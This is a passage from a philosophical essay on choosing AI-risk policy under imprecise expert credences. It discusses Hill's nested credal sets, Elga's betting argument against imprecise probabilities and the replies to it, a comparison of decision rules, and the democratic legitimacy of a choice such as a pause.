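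Hill replaces the single credal set with a series of sets, each inside the next. A small set might contain the views of the leading scientists, and a larger one those of all active researchers. A claim that holds throughout a larger set deserves more confidence. The more important the decision, the larger the set the government should use. It can still apply maximality, Γ-maximin or another rule to that set.

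Suppose the government's most trusted advisers have credences from 2% to 10%, and the whole panel ranges from 0.01% to 25%. Under ordinary maximality, the sceptic at 0.01% is enough to keep inaction admissible. On Hill's approach, the government could treat research as a low-stakes decision and consult only those advisers, all of whom prefer research to inaction. For a pause, it would have to consult the whole panel, which is divided. This approach is an attractive way to stop one extreme opinion from blocking a cheap policy.

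Whether a larger set of expert credences makes a government more or less willing to restrict AI depends on the rule it uses. If a new policy needs unanimous support, a larger set makes restrictions harder to justify. Under Γ-maximin, a larger set can have the opposite effect. Among the original five policies, the threshold package has the lowest worst-case expected loss, at 82 units, when only the inner group is counted, but a pause has the lowest, at 150 units, when the whole panel is. A government using either rule could say that it was being more careful because the stakes were high.

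They would also have to agree on what the stakes are. Choosing research looks like a minor decision judged by its cost, but a major one if it means forgoing a pause. *Confidence in preferences* (2019) proposes that people should defer a decision when its importance exceeds their confidence in the relevant preferences. For a government considering a pause, deferring means letting training continue, so deferring is neutral only if little can go wrong in the meantime.

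### Can these rules lead to a certain loss?

Some philosophers think the problem lies with imprecise probabilities themselves. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. Suppose someone's credence in a claim runs from 10% to 80%, and they know they will be offered two bets, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But A is worth taking on its own only if the probability is below 60%, and B only if it is above 40%. Maximality therefore allows the person to refuse both bets and forgo a certain $5. Someone with a precise credence would always take at least one.

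Under maximality, a government could do worse than miss a certain gain. As the conditional policy showed, the rule permits it to spend money preparing for a late pause and then cancel the pause when the warning sign appears. On every expert's view, this leaves the government worse off than if it had chosen research alone.

A more general argument uses Schervish and colleagues' theorem about lotteries. When the credal set is closed and convex, any plan that an expected-utility maximiser with a single distribution could not have chosen is beaten by some lottery on every distribution in the set. Critics conclude that people may as well adopt one distribution from the start.

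Defenders reply that the theorem is about plans, not beliefs. Some distribution must favour the plan, but the theorem doesn't specify which one, and the planner doesn't have to believe it. A government can meet the condition by choosing an E-admissible plan for the whole sequence of decisions and keeping to it. *Permissive epistemology doesn’t imply precise credences / completeness / non-cluelessness* goes further and holds that imprecise beliefs are compatible with all the usual coherence conditions, except those that simply assume people can rank every pair of options.

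Bradley and Steele (2014) respond directly to Elga in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, arguing that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Someone who refuses bet A hasn't yet turned down a certain gain, because B is still to come. By the time B arrives, the certain gain is no longer available. This explains why neither refusal looks irrational by itself, but it is less convincing for someone who knew from the start that both bets were coming.

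Γ-maximin handles the bets better if the person thinks ahead. After refusing A, they would refuse B too, because its worst expected payoff is a loss of $7.50. After accepting A, they would accept B, because that turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5. Foreseeing this, they accept both. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also argues that Elga hasn't established his conclusion. Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) lists the original paper's passage on a worst-case rule of this kind among its errors.

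Hill adds that standard betting arguments assume people would buy or sell a bet at the same price. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and at least 20 white ones. Someone might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million if a ball drawn from the urn is black, but sell the same bet only for $800,000 or more. Someone with prices like these would never agree to a set of bets that loses money for certain, although they may miss some good deals.

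These answers work well for one person with a good memory. The government that cancelled its pause could have avoided the waste by refusing any policy that every expert ranks below one it had already given up. But governments change, and a new one may not feel bound by its predecessor's plan. Precise probabilities wouldn't solve that problem either. If one government has a credence of 1% and the next has a credence of 20%, each can maximise expected utility and together they can still waste money by reversing each other's policies.

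### Who should make the remaining choice?

The methods give different results for the original packages, as the next table shows. The results differ less once the conditional policy is available, mainly because that policy is never very far from the best option.

| Method | Choice from the original five | Choice with the conditional policy |
|---|---|---|
| Levi's second step | Pause | Pause |
| Minimax regret | Licensing | Conditional policy |
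| Largest share, even scale | Pause | Conditional policy |
| Largest share, log scale | Research | Conditional policy |
| Good enough, limit of 60 units | Threshold | Conditional policy |
| Good enough, limit of 150 units | Pause | Pause |

When a government chooses a method, it is therefore largely choosing a policy. The choice depends on how much caution people want, how much loss they will accept and whose doubts should count most. Hill describes a common division of labour in which experts supply the facts and policymakers, or other representatives of society, supply the values. On that view, the experts' work ends with the table of expected losses and an account of where they disagree. The remaining choice is political, and a technical committee that settled it by picking a decision rule would lack the authority to do so.

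An elected legislature has a better claim to choose. Suppose its members listen to the experts, form their own credences and vote on the packages two at a time. If they agree about the packages' costs and effects, the favourite of the member with the median credence beats every other package. With a median of 5%, that is the threshold package, or the conditional policy if it is on the list. A vote also weights opinions, but it weights them equally because the members have an equal right to decide, not because they are equally likely to be right about AI. If they also disagree about what the policies would do, there may be no package that beats all the others, and the order of the votes could decide the result.

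For the outcome to be legitimate, the legislature would have to settle the list of packages and the voting procedure before anyone knew which package these would favour. Otherwise, whoever controlled the list could add a stricter pause to split the vote, or keep a hopeless option to make another look moderate. Experts who expect the chosen policy to do harm should be able to publish their reasons alongside the decision. The legislature should also set a date for reviewing the policy, and include the cost of reversal in that review, so that a change of government doesn't lead to the wasteful switching described above.

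A fair national vote can justify spending the country's own money on research or accepting slower growth during a pause. It is not enough to justify accepting a high risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe would also kill people who had no vote, and Häggström's demand for the consent of most of humanity applies to them. A country that decides to reduce the risk bears most of the burden itself, though others may have to wait longer for the benefits of AI.
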